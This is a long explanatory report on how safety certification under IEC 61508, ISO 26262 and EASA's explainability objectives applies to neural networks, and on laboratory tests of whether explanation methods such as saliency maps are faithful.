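# Evidence needed before safety-critical industries adopt neural network explanation methods

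## Safety certification, neural networks and explanation methods

A product is safety-critical when its failure can injure or kill people. Examples include aircraft flight controls, railway signals and the emergency shutdown systems of chemical plants. Before such a product goes into use, its maker has to convince someone outside the project that the remaining risk is acceptable. Over several decades, engineers have worked out how to do this for machinery, electronics and ordinary software. Their methods are poorly suited to neural networks, which learn their behaviour from example data instead of having it programmed.

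One proposed remedy is explanation methods, which are procedures that give people information about why a neural network produced an output or why it behaves as it does. Proponents hope engineers could use these explanations to inspect a network roughly as they inspect source code. That only works if the explanations are correct and people make better decisions with them than without them.

### How a conventional product is approved

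IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions carried out by electrical and electronic systems, including their software. Carmakers use a related standard, ISO 26262. Under both, engineers first list the events that could hurt somebody, then decide what the safety function must do about each one and how reliably it must do it. IEC (2022), the commission that publishes IEC 61508, gives the example of a pressure vessel whose valve should open within 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar, at safety integrity level 2. An integrity level sets how rigorous development must be, according to the harm a failure could cause. IEC 61508 has four levels, from level 1, which cuts a risk by a factor of 10 to 100, to level 4, which cuts it by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. For example, if an unprotected plant would kill one person about every ten years, a level 1 function that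 cuts the risk 80-fold would reduce that to one death about every 800 years. ISO 26262 has its own scale, from A to D, with D the strictest.

Hardware wears out at measurable rates, but software fails because somebody specified or wrote it wrongly, so the standards control software mostly through how people develop it. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, reviewed every software process requirement in ISO 26262. They sum up its logic as the principle that enough rigour in development reduces the risk from software failure to an acceptable level. They count 83 software methods in the standard, from coding guidelines to measures of test coverage.

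These methods depend on a chain of steps in which a safety goal becomes a functional requirement, then a technical requirement, a software requirement, a design and finally code. Reviewers check each step against the one before it, and testers check the finished pieces against the requirements they came from. Anyone can then trace a piece of code back to the hazard it is meant to control. The earliest steps appear to matter most. In a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, cited by IEC, investigators put the primary cause in the specification in 44% of cases, compared with 15% for design and implementation.

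The developer sets all this out in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual form, in which a top claim is split into smaller claims until each one rests on a piece of evidence, such as a test report. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) describes certification as a check by an independent body that the developer has met the standard's requirements. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) IEC 61508 does not require a certificate, as the article *safety all the way through* in the trade magazine Operations Engineer points out, but a competent person has to carry out a functional safety assessment.

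The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on its successor closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3*. The draft scope in *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, from the British standards body BSI, allows two classes of AI software, one of which must also meet extra requirements in a separate document.

### Where a trained network breaks the chain

In a simulator, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images, as part of an emergency braking system called SMIRK. They published a complete safety case for it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. Their hazard analysis found that the car can miss a pedestrian or brake for a "ghost", such as a traffic cone that the network has classified as a person. Ghost braking can kill, and the driver cannot counteract it, whereas a driver can still brake for a pedestrian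 the system missed.

The top requirement is that the car brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. To meet it, the network may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and produce at most one false detection per thousand images within 80 metres. These limits apply only in the operational design domain, the conditions under which the component has to work. Here, those conditions are a rural road in clear daylight, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h.

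The chain stops at this point because no line of code defines a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki ask what the specification for recognising one would be. The developer has training images instead, which are a poor substitute because a specification covers every input of a given kind, possibly infinitely many. A training set contains only some of those inputs, and nobody can guarantee that they are representative. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from the European aviation regulator, describes a shift from programming to learning. It proposes "learning assurance", meaning planned evidence that the data, the training and the resulting model meet their requirements.

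Neural networks are also harder to test. An ordinary program may handle every speed above 70 km/h in a single branch, so a tester can let one value stand for the whole range. A neural network has no such ranges, so a correct result on one image is weak evidence that it will classify a similar image correctly. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) points out that contrived noise too faint for a person to notice can change how a network classifies an object. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey whose contributors include engineers at Bosch, Volkswagen and BMW, reports that networks generally do not withstand common disturbances either.

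An assessor would like to know the probability that the network fails on a demand drawn at random from real use. Zhao and colleagues define it as the sum, over every input the network gets wrong, of the probability of meeting that input. For camera images, nobody can compute this sum in full, so testers have to estimate it by sampling. To be 95% confident that the probability is below one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 independent demands without a failure, all drawn from the true mix of operating conditions, and they must start again if the network is retrained.

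Salay and Czarnecki calculated what share of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 remains usable for neural networks, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it.

| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can read the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification exists, but people cannot read the implementation | 26% | 97% |

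The two researchers used their own judgement to decide which methods survive, and they did not score networks with both defects, such as a pedestrian network. Still, the lower row shows where an explanation method might be useful. The methods that drop out include inspections and walkthroughs, in which a person reads the implementation to look for bad logic. The researchers argue that a person could do this for pedestrians even without a specification, since every human is an expert on what a pedestrian looks like. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) is more sceptical. ISO 26262 also requires engineers to trace requirements into the design, and at that time nobody had proved that interpretability methods were complete enough to provide the trace.

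Developers can also write a safety case without explanations. Borg and colleagues assembled 34 pieces of documentation and evidence for SMIRK, whose models do not explain their outputs. The team relied on data requirements, test results and a "safety cage" that rejects images unlike the training data. But they deliberately kept the set of driving conditions minimal, worked only in simulation, and warn against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle. Their work does not show whether an assessor would accept the same argument for a city street.

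### The families of explanation method

Suppose a network of this kind has made the car brake for a traffic cone, and an engineer who has the frame wants to know why. The outputs below are invented examples of what each family of explanation methods produces.

Feature attribution is the most popular family of explanation methods. These methods give each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output, and for images the software usually displays the numbers as a heatmap over the picture. Gradient methods calculate how much the "pedestrian" score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the score and divides it backwards through the network, layer by layer, among the neurons that produced it, until every pixel has a share. LIME works without access to the network's interior. It makes many altered copies of the frame, for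 instance with patches masked out, records the score for each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The weights of that model are the explanation. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a payoff among players. A patch's value is the average change in the score when that patch is added to those already present, taken over every order in which the patches could be added. SHAP estimates these values because even 50 patches have about a quadrillion combinations. For the cone, any of these methods might return a heatmap with a bright spot on the reflective white band.

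A bright spot does not show whether the shape, the colour or the texture mattered. Concept-based methods try to show this by breaking the decision down into concepts that people have words for, such as "striped" or "square-shaped" (examples from Fresz and colleagues). The engineer might learn that "reflective stripe" and "upright shape" raised the score a good deal and that "face" had no effect. But somebody has to choose or name the concepts, so a cause that nobody thought to name is easy to miss.

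A counterfactual explanation is a change to the input that would have altered the output, ideally the smallest such change. Here it might be a copy of the frame in which the band is orange like the rest of the cone and the detection is gone. People find such contrasts natural. For images, however, the smallest change that flips a network's output may be the imperceptible noise described above, from which an engineer learns little except that the network is fragile.

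Example-based methods explain a network's output by showing other images. Some retrieve training images that resemble the frame. Others look for influential instances, the training images that most affected the network's parameters. The direct way to find these is to delete an image, retrain the network and compare the results. McDermid and colleagues call this impractical for large datasets, so researchers use mathematical shortcuts. The engineer might get back a dozen pictures of road workers in high-visibility vests, and the obvious thing to try would then be adding more training images of cones.

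Mechanistic interpretability works from the bottom up, through the network's exact computations, and is the family of methods closest to reading code. It identifies circuits, which are sets of connected neurons that researchers can tie to a particular behaviour. In the cone example, a circuit might be a group of neurons that respond to reflective bands, feeding a group that responds to torsos, which in turn raises the pedestrian score.

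Failure clustering starts from many failures, whereas the other families of methods usually start from a single frame. Software takes the images on which the network went wrong and groups similar ones into failure clusters, whose members appear to share one cause. One cluster might hold cones and bollards with reflective bands, and another might hold missed pedestrians in dark coats against a hedge. The software does not identify the cause, so an engineer has to look through each cluster and work out what its members have in common.

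### Local and global, faithful and plausible

A local explanation concerns a single output, as a heatmap for one frame does. A global explanation concerns the whole model, and an example would be a list of the concepts a detector relies on across all its images. Failure clusters are closer to global than local. McDermid and colleagues note that local methods are far more common for complex models. This is awkward for certification, where the claim to support covers every frame the car will ever meet. Even a correct local explanation, like the result of a single test, may not apply to the next frame.

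Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the network computes. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. A heatmap that highlights a pedestrian's body looks right, and a reviewer would probably pass it, yet the network may depend on the shadow at the pedestrian's feet and fail on an overcast day. A heatmap that highlights the tarmac beside the pedestrian looks wrong, but if it is faithful, it is more valuable because it exposes a fault in the network.

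Plausibility and faithfulness are easy to confuse, even in careful work. McDermid and colleagues compare two networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the hour. Their accuracy is nearly the same, at 86.5% and 87.1%. In one network, an attribution method gave higher importance scores to features that a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths, and the researchers describe that network as more consistent with clinical knowledge. They suggest that such comparisons could help regulators decide which models to approve. Agreement with clinicians is evidence of plausibility, but it supports a conclusion about the networks only if the importance scores are faithful, which requires a different kind of test. The researchers also warn that explanation methods are often approximations, and that presenting them as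 more rigorous than they are leads to unjustified trust.

### Who uses an explanation, and for what

EASA distinguishes four groups who need explanations: people who develop a system, people who approve it, people who work with it, and people who analyse afterwards what it did. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reports that the transparency standard IEEE P7001 also includes bystanders and lawyers. For safety, the four groups are enough, and each has to make a different decision.

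To repair the pedestrian detector, its developer decides whether to collect images of cones, relabel data or change the network. A wrong explanation wastes some work, but the next round of tests may well reveal the error. The assessor decides whether to accept the safety case before any car is on the road, and so wants global information about the model. A wrong explanation is more dangerous at this stage because there may be no further check before the system reaches the public. The accident investigator has to account for one crash and may have to decide whether to ground a fleet. This requires local explanations of the frames before the crash, and global ones to judge whether other cars will fail in the same way.

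The operator decides whether to follow or override an output when it appears. A doctor may have minutes to consider a suggested diagnosis, but a driver does not. SMIRK's network is used when a collision is less than four seconds away, and the system has no driver interface. McDermid and colleagues doubt that drivers of automated cars would find explanations useful during the drive.

EASA separates operational explainability, for the person using the system, from development explainability, for engineers, authorities and investigators, who want detail about the model's inner workings. One explanation will rarely suit everyone. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that the formality regulators and auditors need can conflict with the simplicity end users want, so evidence that an explanation works for one group does not show that it works for another.

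Laboratory tests can check whether an explanation is correct by comparing it with what the network computes. Industrial case studies can test whether the explanation helps engineers find and repair real faults. Experiments with inspectors and operators can measure whether they make better decisions when they see the explanation, or merely follow the system when it is wrong. Only pilot projects and records of use can test whether any benefit continues in service, under real workloads and unexpected conditions.

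## What regulators and standards ask an explanation to do

An assessor can give credit only for evidence that addresses a requirement, so the evidence needed depends on what regulators and standards bodies require of an explanation. Their texts are good evidence of those requirements, but they don't establish that any existing method can meet them. EASA covers the subject in unusual detail, with 19 explainability objectives, numbered EXP-01 to EXP-19, in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024.

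### How EASA's objectives become binding

The concept paper is guidance, and EASA warns that it is not yet definitive or detailed. Each objective states what the applicant (the company seeking approval) should achieve. Many also have an "anticipated means of compliance", which describes the evidence EASA expects to accept.

EASA can still impose the objectives on a particular project through a special condition, an extra requirement for a novel feature that existing rules do not cover. EASA wrote one such condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), after receiving a proposal to build a neural network into an aircraft system, because its specifications for small aeroplanes had no adequate provisions on explainability. The applicant must show compliance with every applicable objective in the main chapter of Issue 01, the concept paper's first edition. EASA reports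 that it already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects in this way.

EASA also limits how critical a neural network's function can be. Aviation has its own integrity levels, called development assurance levels, which run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. Issue 02 limits networks trained on labelled data to level C or below, and models trained on unlabelled data to level D, because EASA does not yet have means of compliance for some of the harder objectives at the higher levels. EASA therefore excludes, for now, any network whose failure alone could bring down an airliner, however well its maker can explain it. EASA also concedes that current technology may not be able to meet some of the objectives.

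### Explanations for engineers, authorities and investigators

EXP-01 to EXP-09 concern development explainability. EASA expects them to apply to every degree of automation, though how deeply depends mainly on how critical the system is. An invented example is a network that finds the runway in a camera image and shows its position on the pilot's display.

Under EXP-01, the applicant lists everyone, other than end users, who will need explanations at any stage of the system's life, along with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise. Under EXP-02, the applicant works out what each of them needs to know. Under EXP-03, it identifies and documents explanation methods that meet those needs, which can be global, local or both.

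EASA expects the needs in EXP-02 to cover at least three goals:

- **Strengthening the link between input and output.** With no code to trace to a requirement, the runway network's developer might show that the output depends on the runway's edges and markings.
- **Detecting residual bias.** This is bias that remains in the network after training, or in the version that runs on the aircraft. The network might do worse on concrete runways, for instance, because most of the training images showed asphalt.
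- **Absence of unintended behaviours.** The network should not, for example, be using a lorry that always parks beside one airport's runway as a landmark.

The last goal is much harder to support than the other two because it is a claim about every input in the operational design domain. One faithful explanation that exposes the lorry fault would refute the claim, but many explanations that show no such fault would not prove it, and neither would many correct outputs.

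EASA names some methods under EXP-03. For explaining an image network as a whole, its examples include pictures of what the network's filters respond to and the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. For single outputs, it mentions saliency maps (a type of heatmap) and local approximations (the approach LIME takes). The list comes from a 2021 project with the company Daedalean, and EASA calls it illustrative. The list does not rank the methods or describe how to check their results.

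The next objectives are about monitoring. EXP-04 requires the system to indicate the level of confidence in its output, based on measurements or on a quantified uncertainty. The system must also detect when its inputs leave the operational design domain (EXP-05), when its outputs leave their performance limits (EXP-06) and when the confidence falls outside the specified level (EXP-07). EXP-08 adds the monitoring results to the data the system records. In the runway example, fog should trigger the input monitor if the developer specified the network only for clear weather.

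EXP-09 requires the applicant to record the operational data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, and to provide the means to retrieve it. EASA expects the airline to use the data to monitor whether it is using the system safely, the manufacturer to look for drift between real inputs and the assumed ones, and accident investigators to reconstruct what happened. The record for investigators has to reproduce the sequence of inputs and outputs accurately, and an airborne system has to store it in a crashworthy memory. The record does not have to contain heatmaps, which an investigator could generate later from the recorded images and the same version of the network.

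Six of these nine objectives, EXP-04 to EXP-09, therefore require no explanation method in the usual sense. For example, the "safety cage" in the SMIRK pedestrian detector does roughly what EXP-05 requires without one. An applicant could satisfy most of EASA's development objectives with monitors and recorders and still know little about why the network produces a given output.

### Why learning assurance comes first

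EASA holds that explaining a neural network is impractical and of little use until learning assurance has given people confidence that the network performs and behaves as intended. This is reasonable, because an explanation of one output cannot show how often the network is right, even if it shows what the network relied on.

EASA also expects explanation methods to support the learning assurance objectives, and it acknowledges that learning assurance may not make the inner design of a complex network transparent enough. For example, a developer might use heatmaps to discover that the training set has too few images of concrete runways, then collect more and repeat the tests. The tests would remain the main evidence that the network works.

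EASA also plans for cases where neither kind of evidence is enough. Its framework has a separate part, safety risk mitigation, for when engineers cannot open the "black box" far enough to satisfy all the objectives. The applicant may then have to deal with the remaining risk in some other way.

### Explanations for the person using the system

Operational explainability depends on how much authority the system has, which EASA grades in levels.

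| Level | What the system does | Need for explanations during operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Sharpens what a person perceives, such as by showing nearby traffic | Nothing beyond existing rules for display design |
| 1B | Helps a person choose, such as by proposing a diversion airport | Yes, to support the person's decision |
| 2A and 2B | Acts itself, while a person oversees it and can override it | Yes, so that the two can work together |
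| 3A | Acts with full authority, while a person monitors it remotely | Yes, so that the person can override it when necessary |
| 3B | Acts without any end user | None |

The need for explanation begins at Level 1B because the system first offers a person something to accept or reject at that level. A pilot reads a Level 1A traffic display much like any other instrument. If a Level 1B assistant recommends diverting to Lyon, the pilot has to judge the advice, and the recommendation alone gives no grounds for doing so. A traffic display that omits an aircraft could be just as harmful as bad advice, so the boundary does not depend on the level of danger. But an explanation would hardly help with the omission, because the pilot would see no output to ask about.

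From Level 1B upwards, the applicant works out which outputs need an explanation (EXP-10) and then designs the explanations around five attributes.

*Understandability* (EXP-11) means the explanation is clear and unambiguous. The user should perceive it correctly, understand it in the context of the task and be able to act on it.

*Relevance* (EXP-12) means that the explanation lets the user assess whether the system's decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests that an explanation might include the goal of the action, the weight given to each factor and the trade-off between cost and risk. It might also name its data sources, because two pilots relying on different weather sources could reach different conclusions.

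*Level of abstraction* (EXP-13 and EXP-14) is the amount of detail in an explanation. Novices may need more than experts, and everyone needs less when time is short. EASA also says that users who trust a system may accept a briefer explanation. Trust is a questionable basis for a design, because a pilot who trusts the system too much would get the least information for noticing an error.

*Timeliness* (EXP-15 and EXP-16) covers when the explanation appears and whether the user can request more. If a system is about to lower the landing gear, the crew should know beforehand, because lowering it changes how the aircraft performs. But in a time-critical situation, EASA sees no need for, or benefit from, a real-time explanation. The user then has to rely on what EASA calls latent explainability, meaning knowledge of the system acquired in training.

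*Validity* (EXP-17) gets a single sentence, in which EASA asks the applicant to ensure that the explanation for each relevant output is valid.

Under the last two objectives, the user should have procedures for handling the monitoring results (EXP-18) and should learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them (EXP-19). EASA does not treat higher trust as proof that an explanation works, noting that an explanation that warns of a malfunction will not increase the user's trust in the system.

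### Which objectives an applicant could fail

Some of these objectives describe a result that an assessor can check. For others, an applicant complies by writing something down.

| Objectives | What would satisfy them | What EASA leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 to EXP-03 | Documents listing people, needs and methods | Whether the methods give correct explanations |
| EXP-04 | A confidence value based on measurement or quantified uncertainty | How accurate the value has to be |
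| EXP-05 to EXP-07 | Monitors that detect when the system is outside its limits | The limits themselves, which are specific to each system |
| EXP-08 and EXP-09 | Records from which investigators can reconstruct events | Very little |
| EXP-10 and EXP-13 to EXP-16 | Documented choices about detail and timing, and further explanation on request | Whether the choices were good ones |
| EXP-11 and EXP-12 | Users who understand the explanation and can judge the output with it | How many users, and how often they may be wrong |
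| EXP-17 | A valid explanation | How to demonstrate validity |

The recording objectives come closest to a conventional pass criterion. An assessor could retrieve the data after a test flight and check whether the sequence of events is complete. Once the limits are fixed, the assessor could also easily test a monitor, for instance by feeding it images from outside the operational design domain and counting how many it misses. The assessor could test the confidence value by checking whether outputs with 90% confidence are right about nine times in ten, but EXP-04 does not set a permitted error.

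Under EXP-12, an applicant must show that users can assess whether a decision is appropriate. To do that, the applicant would need to give users both good and bad decisions and record whether they can tell them apart. A questionnaire on whether pilots like the explanation would not be enough. However, EASA does not describe an experiment with good and bad decisions, so an applicant might offer much weaker evidence.

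The largest gap concerns faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation matches what the network computes. EXP-17 could cover this, since an explanation that misdescribes the network's computation is hardly valid. But EASA offers no anticipated means of compliance for EXP-17, and it applies only to explanations for end users. EXP-01 to EXP-09 contain no equivalent for explanations aimed at engineers and assessors, even though EASA's definition of explainability includes the word "reliable". An applicant could therefore document a heatmap method under EXP-03 and use it to argue that the network has no residual bias, without an explicit objective requiring the heatmaps to be faithful.

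### From guidance to rules

EASA has begun to turn the guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a draft set of detailed specifications with acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. EASA presents it as aviation's response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The draft sets general standards for systems that assist people (Level 1) or cooperate with them (Level 2). Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them as of 10 September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply these standards to individual areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026.

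In Halldale's trade publication *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that the provisions for operational explainability, together with human-centred design, should ensure that operators understand a system's limitations and can intervene safely. This puts more weight on knowing when the system may be wrong than on how it reached a particular answer, and a good monitor could serve that purpose as well as a heatmap. The draft keeps an initial limit on criticality. It also rules out networks that keep learning in service, so an explanation that was correct at approval would not become outdated through further learning.

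EASA also planned to move some topics out of its ethics objectives. Waller's slides from the consultation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, place the user's interaction with the AI under explainability and place over-reliance under human factors. If the final rules keep that division, an applicant might demonstrate good explanations and low over-reliance separately. The two need testing together because an explanation can make people follow a wrong output.

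The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues in Halldale's article that "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical uses on board aircraft, in air traffic control and in maintenance. Taken literally, this would exclude most deep networks. Issue 02 is more permissive because it allows an applicant to mitigate the remaining risk when explanations are inadequate.

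Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026, with comments open until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, as well as symbolic AI and Level 3 systems (EASA, 2026). An unsigned blog post on its opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that EASA has kept the division between operational and development explainability. However, the draft changes the range of situations in which someone is present to receive an explanation. It describes "remote oversight", in which a person intervenes only after an alert, and "delegated oversight", in which an independent system replaces the human monitor. With delegated oversight, nobody would read an explanation during operation, so only the explanations for engineers, authorities and investigators would remain.

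The blog post also reports that EASA treats the operational design domain as a "proxy" for traceability. An applicant who cannot trace an output to a requirement shows instead that the output occurred inside the declared conditions. This reduces the need for explanation methods to reconnect requirements to code, but it makes the applicant's case depend more on how well the developer described and tested those conditions.

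In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) states that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context, and that merely placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask applicants how they handle explanations, alerts, overrides and training, and whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. These questions are useful in an early meeting, but they do not establish what a good answer would be.

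### Road vehicles

Carmakers work with voluntary standards, which are binding only when a law, an approval authority or a contract requires them. ISO 26262 covers faults, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault because the function itself is inadequate. For example, a neural network may miss pedestrians in camera images when the sun is low. The low sun is then a "triggering condition". ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles.

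*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) finds that these three standards and AMLAS, a guidance document on safety arguments for machine learning, describe required outcomes but do not prescribe methods. ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as a safety-related property and requires a safety analysis that identifies AI errors, faults and functional insufficiencies, based on a chain of cause and effect from the triggering condition to the hazardous behaviour. The techniques that engineers may use for analysis include counterfactual analysis and causal Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes with probabilities attached.

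The researchers turned the four texts into 19 criteria across seven stages of development and use. One criterion for hazard identification is that the output "contains a directed causal path from input condition to hazardous behaviour". They then asked whether each of six types of method could satisfy each criterion in principle, and gave two points for yes, one for partly and none for no. To compare methods at a given stage, they took the best score of any causal method, subtracted the best score of any non-causal method, and divided the result by the maximum score. Hazard identification has four criteria, so the maximum score is 8. A structural causal model, which represents causes as a network of arrows, scored 8, and the best non-causal method, counterfactual explanation, scored 3. The gap is (8 − 3) / 8, or about 62%.

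| Type of method | Criteria satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written reasons produced by the driving model | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 2 | 3 | 14 |

They conclude that causal methods are necessary at three stages, which are hazard identification, data management and incident investigation. At the other four, such as verification and monitoring in operation, they find that other methods do equally well or better. They argue that SHAP produces a ranked list, which cannot show a chain of causes however much its quality improves. In one of their examples, a change in brightness caused the failure, but SHAP ranked it eighth.

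This is a sensible warning against picking a method because it is popular. The researchers cite a survey of 84 papers on explaining automated driving, in which SHAP was the most frequent method. But their own ranking depends on reading "causal" in the standards in the strict statistical sense, which requires a method to predict what would happen if somebody changed one variable. They acknowledge that other readings would favour no particular method. One tool also probably doesn't have to deliver the whole chain, because the requirement applies to the safety analysis, and an engineer could build the chain by hand from heatmaps, test results and knowledge of the camera.

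The researchers caution that a method of the right type can still give wrong answers, as one did in their own trial. They took 1,996 real driving clips and altered them in seven ways, such as adding fog or darkness. A direct comparison of the clean and altered clips showed that all seven alterations affected a driving model's planned path. The fitted causal model found only three of these effects, missing those of fog, rain, motion blur and a blocked sensor. It would still receive the full score for containing a directed path. The trial was not a fair test of SHAP either, because the predictive model behind its rankings accounted for only about 12% of the variation in how far the path deviated.

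### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law, and two of its articles bear on explanations. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions that describe their risks and limitations. Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system, and they must stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. Neither article names an explanation method or sets a threshold, so a developer could try to comply by providing clear instructions and a reliable confidence value.

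An amendment in 2026 delayed these duties. The Council of the EU gave it final approval in June ("Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence", EUbusiness, 2026), and it came into force on 27 July. The new dates, given in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026), are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including safety components of critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

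The Act applies to aircraft only indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules must take the high-risk requirements into account, which is why EASA wrote its 2025 proposal. The Act contains similar articles for cars and railways. Engineers in these industries will encounter Articles 13 and 14 mainly as their sector's regulator interprets them.

*Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Act also gives individuals a right to an explanation. This right belongs to people significantly affected by a decision, such as somebody refused a loan, rather than to engineers or assessors.

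### Medical devices, US aviation and the standards still to come

In the United States, an explanation can affect whether medical software counts as a regulated device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that gives recommendations to clinicians is exempt from device regulation if the clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely primarily on the software. This functional requirement is similar to EXP-12 and has legal force. However, the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, a major use of neural networks in medicine.

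For products that do count as devices, the US, Canadian and British regulators jointly published the non-binding *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices: Guiding Principles* in 2024. The principles define transparency as communicating appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, its performance and, "when available", its logic. A manufacturer can therefore follow them without being able to explain individual outputs, if it clearly describes what the device does and how well.

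The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also issued initial guidance on certifying AI, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes. The FAA's 2024 roadmap sets out principles and planned work, such as separate treatment for networks that have finished learning and networks that continue to learn in service, but it does not give applicants a list of explainability objectives comparable to EASA's.

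To complete its means of compliance, EASA intends to draw partly on an industry standard that the European body EUROCAE and the US-based engineering society SAE are writing together. The standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324, was still in development in June 2026 with a target date of December, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026). It might supply the missing test of validity, but it would have force in certification only once regulators accepted it.

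Nuclear regulators face the same problem at an earlier stage. A report on the website of Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, explains that hazard analysis is very difficult for AI applications because they generally lack a specification of expected behaviour and reach decisions opaquely. This is a reason to want explanations, but it does not yet give them a requirement to meet.

Some voluntary documents also cover AI in general. Germany's standards body, DIN (2023), published a specification on explainability, DIN SPEC 92001-3. ISO/IEC (2025) published an international one, ISO/IEC TS 6254, in September 2025. According to its catalogue description, it covers methods for evaluating explainability and the role of explainability in verification and validation. These documents could give an assessor and a developer a shared vocabulary, but the two would still have to agree on how faithful an explanation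 must be for a particular brake or runway display.

| Text | Legal status | What it asks for | Method or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, binding in a project through a special condition | 19 objectives for developers, authorities, investigators and users | Methods as illustrations, no threshold for faithfulness |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary standards | Triggering conditions and chains of cause and effect | Techniques listed, none prescribed |
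| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Law, with high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Output that people can interpret, oversee and override | Neither |
| US 21st Century Cures Act | Law in force | A basis that clinicians can review, as a condition of exemption | Neither |
| Joint medical-device principles | Non-binding | Clear information, with the device's logic "when available" | Neither |
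| FAA roadmap | Non-binding | Principles for assuring the safety of AI | Neither |
| EUROCAE ED-324 | In development in June 2026 | A common basis for approving AI in aviation | Depends on the final text |

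## Laboratory tests of whether explanations are correct

EASA asks for valid explanations but does not describe how an applicant could demonstrate validity. This is difficult because nobody has a true explanation to compare with. An engineer needs the heatmap because they don't already know why the pedestrian network reacted to a traffic cone. Researchers therefore test for properties that a correct explanation should have. For example, a heatmap should change when the network changes, and the network's output should fall when researchers remove the parts of the image that the heatmap marks. Researchers can also plant a known cause in the data, or measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes only slightly.

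### Randomising the network's weights

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Replacing the weights with random numbers should therefore change an explanation of what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based a test on this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed a heatmap, randomised the weights of the network's last layer and computed the heatmap again. They then worked back towards the input, one layer or block at a time, until all the weights were random. At each step they compared the new heatmap with the original, for instance by rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

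In a companion test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network cannot have learned what the objects look like, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps hardly changed even when the whole network was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without using the network. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, had mixed results. After the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, the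 plus and minus signs in its heatmap no longer matched those in the original, but a bird was still recognisable, so a reviewer who only looked at the picture would probably have accepted it.

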